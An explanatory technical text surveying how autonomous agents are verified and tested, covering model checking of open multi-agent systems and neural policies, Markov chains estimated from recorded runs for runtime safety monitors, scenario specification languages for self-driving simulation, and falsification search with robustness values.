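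That result assumes that the number of agents stays the same throughout a run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents join and leave at any time, and proved that verification is then undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every such system and specification. Their proof builds a simple computer out of agents. Its memory is a few counters, and each counter's value is the number of agents in a particular state. The environment adds one to a counter by recruiting a newly arrived agent, and an agent subtracts one by leaving. A checker that worked for every open system could decide whether any given computer of this kind halts from every starting state, which mathematicians had already proved no program can do.

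The theorem does not rule out checkers for particular kinds of system. Kouvaros and colleagues describe one kind in which an agent responds only to which actions the others perform, not to who performs them or how many do. They give each agent two extra states, "not yet arrived" and "gone", which turns an open system into one with a fixed but unknown number of agents. Existing methods can check such a system. This works because they assume that only finitely many agents join in any one run.

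The tool MCMAS-OP checked a model of robots that move along a track with four positions and must stop in the right area. The model had 1.49 million states and took 30 seconds to build, and the result holds for any number of robots. A second example, with trains that share a tunnel, had only 45 states. The tool confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, but showed that a red signal does not always turn green again. A train can leave the system while inside the tunnel, for instance by losing its connection, and the signal then stays red forever. This failure could not occur with a fixed set of trains.

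These models have no probabilities, and all the agents in them follow the same rules. People in a car park watch particular neighbours and behave differently from one another, so the result for robots on a track doesn't apply to them.

### Neural-network policies in a closed loop

A trained network has no plans or guards to inspect, but tools can still check its behaviour. Many tools examine one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The tool must show that the network never chooses "forward", whatever small errors the distance sensor makes. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still cause an accident, because small errors add up over a long run. A closed-loop check also includes the environment's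 response to each action.

One way to verify a learned policy is to build a model from the action its neural network outputs in every reachable state. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies this method to a policy for maintaining a network of bridges. The tool starts in the initial state, gives the neural network its observation, and receives an action. It adds every state that this action could lead to, with its probability, and repeats the process for each new state until none are left. A model checker such as Storm then analyses the resulting model, called the induced Markov chain.

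This method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size affects verification only through the time it takes to produce an output. Researchers have used a language model as the policy. The number of reachable states limits the method. If each bridge had ten possible conditions, six bridges would have a million combinations. The method also needs discrete states, so it can't directly handle a position or speed that can take any value in a range.

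For continuous quantities, tools bound the network's outputs over whole regions of states. For example, a network might take one input, x, between 0 and 1, score "left" as x and "forward" as x − 0.1, and choose the action with the higher score. The simplest method computes the range of each score separately, giving 0 to 1 for "left" and −0.1 to 0.9 for "forward". Because these ranges overlap, the tool can't rule out "forward", even though the score for "left" is always 0.1 higher.

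The tool can solve this by splitting the region. If it cuts the range of x into eleven equal pieces, the lowest score for "left" within each piece is above the highest score for "forward", and the proof succeeds. But if ten inputs each need eleven pieces, there are about 26 billion regions to check. Better tools track how each score depends on the inputs, and could handle this small example without splitting. In the worst case, however, the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

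To check the network together with the system it controls, the tool takes a region of starting states, bounds the actions the network may choose there, and uses the equations of motion to compute a region that contains every possible next state. It then repeats this from the new region. Each region is somewhat too large, and the excess carries over to the next step. After enough steps, the region may include a wall that no real run would hit, which makes the check inconclusive.

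A barrier function can prove an agent safe without following its run step by step. It assigns each state a number, positive at the start and negative in every unsafe state. If no single step can take the number from positive to negative, the agent always stays safe. But engineers often have to train a second network to find such a function, and then verify that network too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that these methods shift the work of verification rather than remove it.

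Their July 2026 survey suggests that closed-loop verification is still far behind checking single decisions. Only three entries in its table of tools cover more than one step, and two of those give only probabilistic guarantees. The survey also describes verifying temporal logic properties as intractable for systems with many dimensions or long runs.

Networks with memory are even harder to verify. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, and its action depends on both that list and the current observation. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods which turn such a network into a finite diagram scale exponentially with the length of the list. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proves that verifying temporal-logic properties of agents that use such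 networks is undecidable in general. This holds even for a single agent that observes everything in an environment that only returns the agent's last action as its next observation, so the difficulty comes entirely from the agent.

### Learning the chain from recorded runs

All these methods need a model of the environment, and nobody has an accurate one for a household or a website. Another approach is to record the agent at work and estimate a Markov chain from the recordings. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict violations early, whereas many runtime monitors react only when a violation has happened or is about to.

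1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one state of the chain.
2. The software records runs of the agent and converts each moment into one of these states.
3. It counts how often each state follows each other state. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 times, which gives a probability of about 17%.
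4. It adds one to the count of every step that is physically possible. Otherwise an accident that never occurred in the recordings would get a probability of zero.
5. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the present state and uses PRISM to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The fourth step matters a lot when data are scarce. Suppose the recordings contain 30 visits to a state with three possible successors, and none of those visits led to an accident. The estimated chance of an accident is then 1/33, or about 3%, which comes entirely from the added count.

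The engineer picks an error ε and a failure chance δ. With enough recorded runs, the chain's estimate of the probability of staying safe is within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.1 and a failure chance of 5%, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, the full guarantee is impractical because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps and informative steps are very rare. A weaker guarantee, covering only the property the monitor checks, needs between 185 and 1,016 runs.

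Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their experiments. They acknowledge this and wanted to see whether the monitor is useful anyway. An error of 0.1 would also be large for a safety claim, because the true chance of staying safe could be 89% when the chance calculated from the chain is 99%.

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't contain a language model. The monitor warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios. In three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, which leaves little time to brake, and the monitor itself needs about a tenth of a second. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm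 on every safe run.

For household tasks, the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent (threshold 0.9) | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent (threshold 0.9) | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent prevents most accidents mainly because the agent then does very little. The warnings are more impressive because they removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. This result is good evidence that the monitor helps, but much weaker evidence that the chain's probabilities are right, since a monitor can improve behaviour with quite inaccurate probabilities as long as it ranks dangerous states below safe ones.

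### Testing whether the chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which estimates a chain in a similar way but tests it before anyone relies on it. The software groups similar steps from a language-model agent's runs, such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, and treats each group as a state. Two further states, success and failure, end the run. An engineer can then compute the chance of success within any number of steps. For the corridor robot crossing quickly, the same calculation gives a 97.2% chance of success within two attempts.

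The first test compares how long successful runs take in the chain and in the recordings. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and rejects the chain if a gap of that size would be unlikely by chance. The second test checks whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the present one. It fits another chain that includes this dependence and compares the two chains with the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. If the chain with more memory scores better, the software rejects the simpler one. The engineer should then divide the recordings into more uniform groups, define the states differently, or use a richer model.

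Both tests are necessary. When the researchers generated 15 sets of runs from a process with two steps of memory, the test of run lengths rejected none of them and the memory test rejected all 15. The combined test made no false rejections on 30 sets from a true Markov chain.

In the main experiment, the researchers fitted Markov chains to 200 runs for each of seven simulated agent designs and predicted the results of 200 others. The predicted chance of success by a given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. But the runs themselves came from artificial Markov chains with some noise added. The experiment therefore shows that the software can recover a chain when there is one, but it doesn't test whether real language-model agents behave like chains. The researchers propose trying recordings from two well-known agent benchmarks next.

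### When can an agent with a long memory be treated as a Markov chain?

An agent that remembers a great deal can still be modelled as a Markov chain, as long as each state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next.

A Markov chain learned from recordings can predict breaches that never happen if its states record only the latest step. For example, a customer-service agent might confirm the customer's identity in half of its conversations, then exchange a greeting, receive a request, and open the order only if it has confirmed the identity. This agent never breaks the rule against opening orders for unconfirmed customers. In the recordings, it opens the order after half of all requests, so the chain gives a 50% probability of opening the order whether or not the identity was confirmed. The chain therefore predicts a breach in a quarter of all conversations, when the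 true figure is zero.

TraceToChain's tests would probably accept this chain. The greeting separates the identity check from the request, so looking back one extra step reveals nothing, and all the conversations have the same length. Adding the fact "identity confirmed" to the state fixes the problem. Wang and colleagues similarly add a countdown to the state for traffic rules with deadlines. For example, whether a car has broken the rule to stop within ten seconds of a yellow light depends on when the light changed.

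A Markov chain fitted to an agent's runs can leave out the difficulty of the task as well as the agent's memory. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest. A chain fitted to all the runs together has a 50% success rate, so it predicts that two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. They actually both succeed 50% of the time, because the task is equally difficult on each attempt. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends looking for this kind of gap as a sign that repeated runs aren't independent.

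In principle, an engineer could put the whole history into the state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for a language model's text. Each state is the entire text so far, and each step adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. This keeps all the relevant information, but the number of states grows so quickly that the method follows only the likeliest tokens and sends all the others to a state that ends the run. With three tokens per step, there are 59,049 possible texts after ten steps. If those three tokens have a combined probability of 90% at each step, the model would write one of these texts only about 35% of the time. Finding no biased text among them does not rule out bias in what it writes the other 65% of the time.

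A chain of whole histories is also useless for learning from recordings, because hardly any history occurs twice, which leaves almost nothing to count. The engineer has to choose a short list of facts instead, and that list may leave something out. ProbGuard's error bound doesn't cover such an omission, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers only errors in the estimated probabilities for the states the software was given. A longer list makes an omission less likely, but ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, and thirty recorded runs would probably leave most of them unvisited.

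## How is a scenario specification turned into simulations that can be run?

Engineers who have no good mathematical model of an agent can still run the agent in a simulator. Each run needs a concrete scenario, which fixes every starting condition and parameter. Testing how a car handles overtaking may take thousands of concrete scenarios, and engineers who wrote them by hand would miss any situation they didn't think of. They can instead write one scenario specification, a formal description of a class of situations, and have software generate the concrete scenarios from it. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for self-driving cars.

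### One overtaking manoeuvre at four levels

The usual vocabulary for scenarios grew out of PEGASUS, a German government-funded project on testing automated cars. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines three levels of scenario (functional, logical and concrete) because car developers have conflicting requirements. Safety experts looking for hazards want to discuss a scenario in ordinary language, while a simulator needs numbers. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates the fourth level, abstract, to 2021 and places it between functional and logical.

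| Level | An overtaking manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a car catches up with a slower one, moves to the lane on its left, passes it and moves back in front of it |
| Abstract | Car 1 starts 10–20 m behind car 2 in the same lane. Later it is in the lane to the left of car 2, then 1–10 m ahead, and finally 5–10 m ahead in the same lane |
| Logical | Starting gap 10–20 m; car 1 drives at 25–35 m/s and car 2 at 18–24 m/s; car 1 moves out when the gap has shrunk to 6–9 m and moves back when it is 5–10 m ahead |
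| Concrete | Starting gap 14 m; speeds 30 and 22 m/s; car 1 moves out at 8 m and back at 7 m |

The abstract version comes from *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026). The numbers in the last two rows are illustrative.

A logical scenario sets out the steps and leaves some quantities open. An abstract scenario lists conditions and leaves everything else free, including the order of manoeuvres. In an example from Neurohr and colleagues, three cars are stuck behind a tractor on a country road, and two cars are coming the other way. The specification says only that the three cars start behind the tractor and end up ahead of it, and that the oncoming cars get past. The three cars can overtake in 6 different orders and end up in 6 different orders. The oncoming cars can pass before, between or after the overtakings in 10 ways. That makes 360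 combinations, not counting differences in speed. A logical scenario would have to spell all of these out as parameters, which Neurohr and colleagues consider practically impossible.

An abstract scenario is harder to turn into tests than a logical one. With a logical scenario, software can produce thousands of concrete scenarios in seconds by drawing a value from each range. With an abstract scenario, it has to solve a system of constraints, and for some logics no program can always do that. Checking whether a recorded run fits the description is fairly easy for an abstract scenario, because its conditions are already statements about a trace, but awkward for a logical one.

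The word "concrete" also has two meanings. A concrete scenario may fix the position of every car at every moment, or it may fix only the starting conditions and parameters and let the positions depend on how each car drives. Testers need the second kind, because a car can't respond to what happens in the simulation if all its positions are fixed in advance.

### Two kinds of scenario language

Scenic is a programming language for writing probability distributions. As Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, describe it, a program defines a distribution over scenes (arrangements of objects at one moment) and over what the agents in them do afterwards. For example, the line

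Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))

places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the viewpoint and up to 10 metres to either side, with every position equally likely. Anything the author leaves out takes a default value, so this car faces the way the traffic flows. Two more lines are enough to describe a badly parked car, at 10 to 20 degrees to the kerb.

The author can also state requirements. Scenic discards any scene in which objects overlap or a requirement fails, and samples another. The author can also apply requirements to a whole run with "require always" and "require eventually", which correspond to the operators □ and ◇. To generate overtaking scenarios, an author could give two cars random positions and suitable behaviours, and require that car 1 is eventually ahead of car 2.

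Rejecting samples can be slow. If three independent requirements each hold in one sample out of ten, only one in a thousand meets all three. Fremont and colleagues reject fewer samples by first ruling out some regions that contain no valid scenes, but Neurohr and colleagues point out that this kind of sampler may repeatedly fail to find a valid scene even when some exist.

A requirement can also hide failures. One example in the Scenic paper requires the viewpoint car to eventually enter an intersection. If that car is the agent under test and it crashes on the way, the run violates the requirement, so Scenic discards it. Such requirements should therefore restrict only the environment and be included in the assumptions φ of Russell and colleagues' general theorem. Conditions on the agent's conduct belong in ψ.

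OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) is an industry standard from the standards association ASAM. ASAM (2026) describes version 2.2.0, released in March 2026, as declarative, meaning the author states what should happen but not how. The overtaking specification has three consecutive phases for car 1, while car 2 simply drives. The condition "lane(left_of: v2, at: end)" specifies where car 1 must be when the first phase ends, but not when it changes lane or how sharply. An older XML version of the standard describes scenarios step by step. *OSC2Runner* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) estimates that a scenario takes 150 to 300 lines in XML but only 20 to 50 in the newer language. The newer files are shorter partly because they leave decisions to the software. According to ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, how an action is carried out depends on the platform and lies outside the standard, so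 two tools can produce quite different simulations from the same file.

The two languages also support different conclusions from a series of passes. Scenarios drawn independently from a Scenic program are a random sample, so a series of passes gives a statistical bound on how often the agent fails. The overtaking specification in OpenSCENARIO DSL contains no probabilities, so the runs a solver finds are not a random sample, and passing them gives no such bound.

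### RoadLogic, step by step

RoadLogic is an open-source program that generates simulations from OpenSCENARIO DSL in five steps. Commercial tools exist, but Bartocci and colleagues say RoadLogic is the first open-source one. It handles only part of the language and only motorway-like roads.

1. It translates the specification into a symbolic automaton, a small machine with conditions on the arrows between its states. The overtaking automaton has four arrows in a row, one for each condition in the abstract version. In model checking, a similar machine recognises traces that violate a requirement. This one recognises traces that count as overtaking.
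2. It turns the automaton into a planning problem. The road becomes a grid of cells, each one metre long and one lane wide, and time advances in steps of, say, one second. In each step every car may change its speed and move across by at most one lane. Extra rules forbid collisions, stopping, excessive speeds and lane changes in consecutive steps. The automaton's conditions become goals that the cars must reach in order.
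3. It gives this problem to Clingo, a solver for answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the solver looks for a set of facts consistent with all of them. Clingo tries a short plan first and adds one step at a time until it can meet every goal. RoadLogic then reads off a list of waypoints for each car, with a time limit for reaching them.
4. A motion planner called FrenetiX drives the cars from waypoint to waypoint in a simulator. It repeatedly generates short candidate paths, discards those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and picks the one with the lowest cost, where the cost reflects things like risk and abrupt steering.
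5. A monitor runs the recorded trace through the automaton. If the trace doesn't fit, or a car missed a waypoint, RoadLogic rejects the run and makes a new plan.

Here is a simplified plan in which car 1 covers 10 metres per step and car 2 covers 5.

| Step | Car 1 | Car 2 | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m, right lane | 12 m, right lane | 12 m behind, same lane |
| 1 | 10 m, left lane | 17 m, right lane | In the lane to the left |
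| 2 | 20 m, left lane | 22 m, right lane | |
| 3 | 30 m, left lane | 27 m, right lane | 3 m ahead |
| 4 | 40 m, right lane | 32 m, right lane | 8 m ahead, same lane |

On the grid, car 1 changes lanes in a single step, whereas a real car needs time to cross over. At these speeds, car 1 is between 5 and 10 metres ahead only from 3.4 to 4.4 seconds after the start. If the driven car gets back into the right lane after 4.4 seconds, it is too far ahead to meet the last condition unless it slows down. A correct plan can therefore lead to an incorrect run, which is why RoadLogic needs the monitor.

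Bartocci and colleagues tested RoadLogic on seven specifications: following a car, four versions of overtaking, changing lanes, and avoiding a parked vehicle. They first generated ten scenarios from each, which took only minutes for most specifications. All 70 scenarios conformed to their specifications. But scenarios from the same specification were very similar, because Clingo usually makes a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one.

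Bartocci and colleagues measured the similarity of two runs by dividing the number of grid cells that both occupy by the number that at least one occupies. If two runs each occupy 100 cells and share 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. The measure ignores timing, so two runs over the same cells score 1 even if one is slow and the other dangerously fast. They acknowledge that it may miss differences in speed.

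In a second experiment, they drew starting distances and other parameters at random before calling the solver, and attempted 50 scenarios for each specification. The scenarios varied much more, but some runs no longer conformed to their specifications and others timed out. The version of overtaking in which car 2 must keep its lane timed out especially often.

Even a run that conforms may not be what the author intended. In one such run, car 1 moved into the left lane, and car 2 later moved into the same lane behind it. The monitor was right to accept the run because every condition held, but the researchers had meant car 2 to stay in its lane. To prevent this, they require car 2 to be in lane 0 at the start and at the end. As printed, this makes the problem worse. They number lanes from the left, so lane 0 is the leftmost, and car 1 can get to the left of car 2 only if car 2 leaves that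 lane in between. The new condition allows this because it applies only at the start and end. They probably meant another lane number, but the monitor can't detect such a mistake because it only checks runs against the specification.

Gamage and Gamage avoid using a solver. Their program, OSC2Runner, compiles OpenSCENARIO DSL into behaviour trees, structures of conditions and actions that the simulator evaluates at every time step. They object that calling an external solver, as RoadLogic does, causes delays that disturb the simulation's timing, but this seems misplaced because RoadLogic's solver finishes before the simulation starts. OSC2Runner has the advantage of predictability, but scenario writers have to specify much more about how events happen. In the main example, the script for a lorry cutting in also dictates the endangered car's evasive lane change. The example shows that the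 compiler works, but a tester would have to remove the lines for the lane change before using the script to test a self-driving car.

### Making the other road users react

The other actors in a simulation have to respond to what the agent does. If a pedestrian instead steps out exactly four seconds into every run, a car that brakes early will never encounter her.

In Scenic, an author can write a basic behaviour and list the conditions that interrupt it. Fremont and colleagues describe a driver who follows her lane, starts to pass when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead, and takes avoiding action whenever a collision is less than five seconds away. The last rule takes priority, so it applies even while she is passing. When the danger is over, she resumes what she was doing. In RoadLogic, the motion planner makes the cars react, but it also makes them drive carefully because it rejects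 unsafe paths. Testing how an agent copes with reckless drivers would require a different planner.

In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) gave simulated pedestrians beliefs and goals. They programmed the pedestrians in Jason, a language for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, so the BDI programs are part of the test environment rather than the system being verified. The pedestrians' goal was to create a useful test of whether a car avoids collisions. The car drove along a 99-metre street at 9 m/s, and a test counted as successful if a pedestrian entered its path roughly 12 to 21 metres ahead. The car could not stop in time for anyone who stepped out closer than 12 metres, and an unavoidable collision reveals little about its decisions.

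They compared four kinds of pedestrian, with 1,000 runs for each kind. These are the results with three pedestrians on the street.

| Pedestrian behaviour | Successful tests | Lines of code | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 42.7% | 23 | 0.09 s |
| Walks along the pavement and crosses at a random time | 56.0% | 82 | 0.08 s |
| Walks along the pavement and crosses when the car is near | 85.5% | 86 | 0.37 s |
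| The same, but the group elects one pedestrian to cross | 71.7% | 235 | 0.49 s |

Simulated pedestrians that watched for the car produced twice as many useful tests as those that moved at random. They also spent less time standing in the road, which makes the tests more realistic. The extra computing time is small compared with what a detailed driving simulation needs. The advantage shrinks as the street gets more crowded, because with enough pedestrians moving at random, one is nearly always in the car's way.

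The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows, where the pedestrians differ only in when they decide to cross. Four extra lines of code raised the success rate from 56.0% to 85.5%. The negotiation in the last row needed nearly three times as much code and did worse, because only one pedestrian gets a chance to cross. It did slightly better only when there was a single pedestrian, who had nobody to negotiate with. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from a simple distance trigger, which takes a few lines of Scenic. Beliefs and goals may help more when actors have to coordinate, such as when two cars box in a third, but Chance and colleagues didn't test that.

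The car in these tests never braked or steered, so the experiment measured how often the pedestrians created a dangerous situation, not whether they exposed any faults. A car that slows down when it detects someone near the kerb would change the timing, which might make the success rates quite different.

### Language models as authors

Many people who know what should be tested can't write Scenic or OpenSCENARIO DSL. Several recent systems let them describe a situation in ordinary language or supply a crash report, from which a language model writes the specification. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) warns that these specifications can be valid code but describe implausible situations.

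The easiest thing to check is the form of the model's output. In *AgentDrive* (2026), the model fills in a structured description, and software compares this with a schema, a list of permitted fields and values. If the description breaks the schema, the software tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Another approach is to give the model less to write. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), the model writes an intermediate description in a fixed grammar, and templates turn this into a Scenic program. *PlannerForge* (2026) goes further and uses the model mainly to interpret the request, while ordinary software builds the road map and works out how the vehicles move. This prevents the model from producing an impossible junction, but it can still misread "light traffic" as "heavy traffic". A schema alone would not catch that mistake, because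 both values are permitted.

The next check is to run the program, because a grammatical program can still put a car where the map has no road. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which a small model trained specially for the task wrote Scenic programs. Of these, 99.9% compiled, but only 58.7% produced a working simulation.

A program that runs may still simulate the wrong scenario. Bauerfeind and colleagues tested 13 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 30 scenario descriptions, each with a reference program. They scored each output by the number of character edits needed to turn it into the reference program, and asked 11 researchers to rate the outputs of five models. This score matched the researchers' ratings better than the other text comparisons did. It is useful for ranking models but is poor evidence of whether any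 single program is correct, because "Range(10, 20)" and "Range(10, 200)" differ by one character and describe very different traffic.

Testers usually have no reference program for a new request, so *PCASim* (2026) compares the generated specification with the request itself. Before any code runs, it checks that the specification includes the attributes and behaviours the user mentioned. This should catch a missing pedestrian, but it is less likely to catch a condition the user took for granted, such as car 2 staying in its lane. RoadLogic's monitor wouldn't help, because it would be built from the same faulty specification. But an engineer can read a specification of 20 to 50 lines, and watching a few of the generated runs would probably reveal the missing condition, as it did for Bartocci and colleagues.

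### What it means to cover a scenario space

Testers want to know how much of the scenario space their generated scenarios cover. Menzel and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the systematic method they cite for choosing test values offered no way to determine meaningful coverage. Several coverage measures now exist, and they can give very different results for the same set of tests.

The most obvious measure of coverage counts parameter values. The logical overtaking scenario has five parameters, so dividing each range into ten intervals gives 100,000 combinations. The tester could instead cover every pair of intervals. The 10 pairs of parameters have 100 combinations each, or 1,000 in total, and each run covers 10 of them, so she needs at least 100 runs. This takes far fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a small gap,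 a fast car behind and a late return to the lane.

OpenSCENARIO DSL has built-in support for coverage, and ASAM describes tools that collect parameter data from successful tests. Recording what happened in a run is safer than recording what the scenario's author asked for. If the agent brakes and never overtakes, the run has not tested the planned distance for moving back into the lane, even if the input file sets one.

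Parameter counts also leave out the order of events. In the tractor example, a thousand runs with different speeds could all cover just one of the 360 combinations. A tester can count those combinations separately, but their number grows quickly. With five cars behind the tractor and two coming the other way, the same formula gives 302,400.

Chance and colleagues instead count the tests that trigger the rule being checked. A rule about pedestrians who step into the road holds trivially in a run where nobody does. When three pedestrians moved at random, 57% of the tests either had nobody step into the road or had someone step out too late for the car to stop. Counting these tests as passes would greatly overstate how well the car had been tested.

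Variety is a weaker goal than coverage, and easier to measure. In *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*, Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021) wrote 25 Scenic programs based on two collections of driving data and on American crash statistics. They used five programs to test a neural network that predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and scored how widely the sampled values spread over their permitted ranges. Tests with similar variety can differ greatly in difficulty. Two of the programs scored 0.54 and 0.56, but the network failed in 2.5% of the runs from one and 51% of the runs from the other, which involved turns across an intersection.

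All these measures treat the specification as the whole space of scenarios. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that a verbal description of where and when a car should operate covers more than the parameters used to represent it, and calls this mismatch a major source of inadequate specifications. For example, "a car overtakes a slower one" includes overtaking on a wet road, past a driver who speeds up, or with a motorcycle coming up between the lanes. The five parameters of the logical scenario include none of these conditions, so a tester could run all 100,000 combinations without testing any of them.

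## How are scenarios searched for failures, and what does a pass prove?

Running all 100,000 combinations of the overtaking scenario would take 69 days at a minute per simulation. The tester would learn little from most of those runs, because a reasonably good agent passes nearly all of them. She can save time by using each result to choose the next run. To do this, she needs to know how close each run came to failing, not just whether it passed.

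### The robustness value

The robustness value is the margin by which a trace meets a specification (positive) or breaks it (negative). Suppose a car must always keep a distance of more than 2.5 m, and the simulator records five distances.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Distance − 2.5 (m) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The robustness value is 0.4, the smallest number in the bottom row. If the car had come as close as 2.2 m, the value would have been −0.3.

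The value of an "always" rule is its smallest margin at any moment, because a single bad moment breaks the rule. The value of an "eventually" rule is its largest margin, because one good moment is enough. Joining two rules with "and" gives the smaller of their values, and joining them with "or" gives the larger.

Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. The software looks for the scenario with the lowest robustness value, and any value below zero is a failure. A run that scored 0.4 is a better starting point for the search than one that scored 40, although both passed.

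The robustness value can be misleading. If a rule combines a distance with a speed, the software compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects where it searches. The value also covers only the recorded moments, and the car may have been closer between them. Some rules can only be kept or broken. For example, a customer-service agent either opened the order before authentication or didn't, so the value doesn't show which passing runs were close to failing.

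### VerifAI's search loop

VerifAI is a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that searches for failures in simulation. The search runs in a loop (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019).

1. The engineer defines what may vary, often with a Scenic program. This could include the positions, speeds and colours of the cars.
2. A sampler picks a value for each of these, which gives a concrete scenario.
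3. The simulator runs the scenario and returns a trace.
4. A monitor computes the trace's robustness value. If the trace breaks the specification, VerifAI adds the scenario to a table of failures.
5. The sampler uses the score to choose the next values, and the loop repeats.

Uniform random sampling does not use earlier results, and neither does the Halton sequence, a fixed list of points spread evenly over the ranges. Other samplers use earlier scores to choose new points. Cross-entropy sampling shifts towards values that led to failures, while Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of the score across the whole space and uses it to pick the next point.

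In one experiment, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. VerifAI could vary the positions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. A tester writing scenarios by hand would probably not have thought to vary the colour.

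Engineers can use such failures to improve the agent. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to find conditions in which an aircraft strayed from the centreline or left the runway entirely. They identified the causes and retrained the network, which removed several kinds of failure. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* used the same toolkit to search 1,294 simulated cases before tests on a real track.

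### Searching widely and searching deeply

A sampler that learns from failures may keep finding the same one. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a sampler based on the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while still trying the others. It divides the range of each parameter into intervals and gives interval j the score

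Q_j = μ_j + √(2 ln t / T_j)

where μ_j is the share of runs from that interval that failed, T_j is the number of runs from it, and t is the total number of runs. The next run uses the interval with the highest score. The first term favours intervals that have produced failures, and the second favours intervals that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a parameter has two intervals. The first has produced 10 failures in 40 runs and the second none in 4. Their scores are 0.69 and 1.38, so the sampler tries the second interval next. If the second interval still produces no failures, its score drops below the first's after about a dozen more runs.

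The sampler scores each parameter separately, so its scores can fail to show which combinations of values cause failures. Suppose a car fails when the gap is small and the other driver is fast, or when the gap is large and the other driver is slow. Each interval of gap or speed may then have the same failure rate by itself. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest future work on which parameters belong together.

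The samplers ran on seven driving scenarios for 30 minutes each. A run failed if the car's centre came within 5 metres of another vehicle's. The bandit sampler found slightly fewer failures than cross-entropy sampling, but its failures were more varied. Running five simulations in parallel multiplied the number of completed runs by 2.73 to 5.04, depending on the scenario.

Viswanadha and colleagues also searched for runs that break several rules at once. Five other cars drove towards an intersection, and a separate rule required the tested car to stay 5 metres from each. A "rulebook" ranked the rules by importance, and the sampler worked from scenarios that broke some rules towards scenarios that broke more. With either of two rankings, it found runs that broke four rules using one simulator and all five using five simulators. Without a ranking, it found runs that broke three rules using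 one simulator and four using five.

Cross-entropy sampling found no failures when the rules were combined so that only a run breaking all five counted as a failure. A run that broke four rules counted as safe, so the sampler could not build on it as the bandit sampler had. This suggests engineers should keep rules separate during a search, even if they care most about the combined result.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searches for failures by making small changes to runs that passed with a near miss, since near misses are much more common than failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) runs many tests on a stand-in, such as a simulator, to choose a few tests for the real target, where each test takes more resources. Across driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking, this method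 found up to twice as many failures as random sampling.

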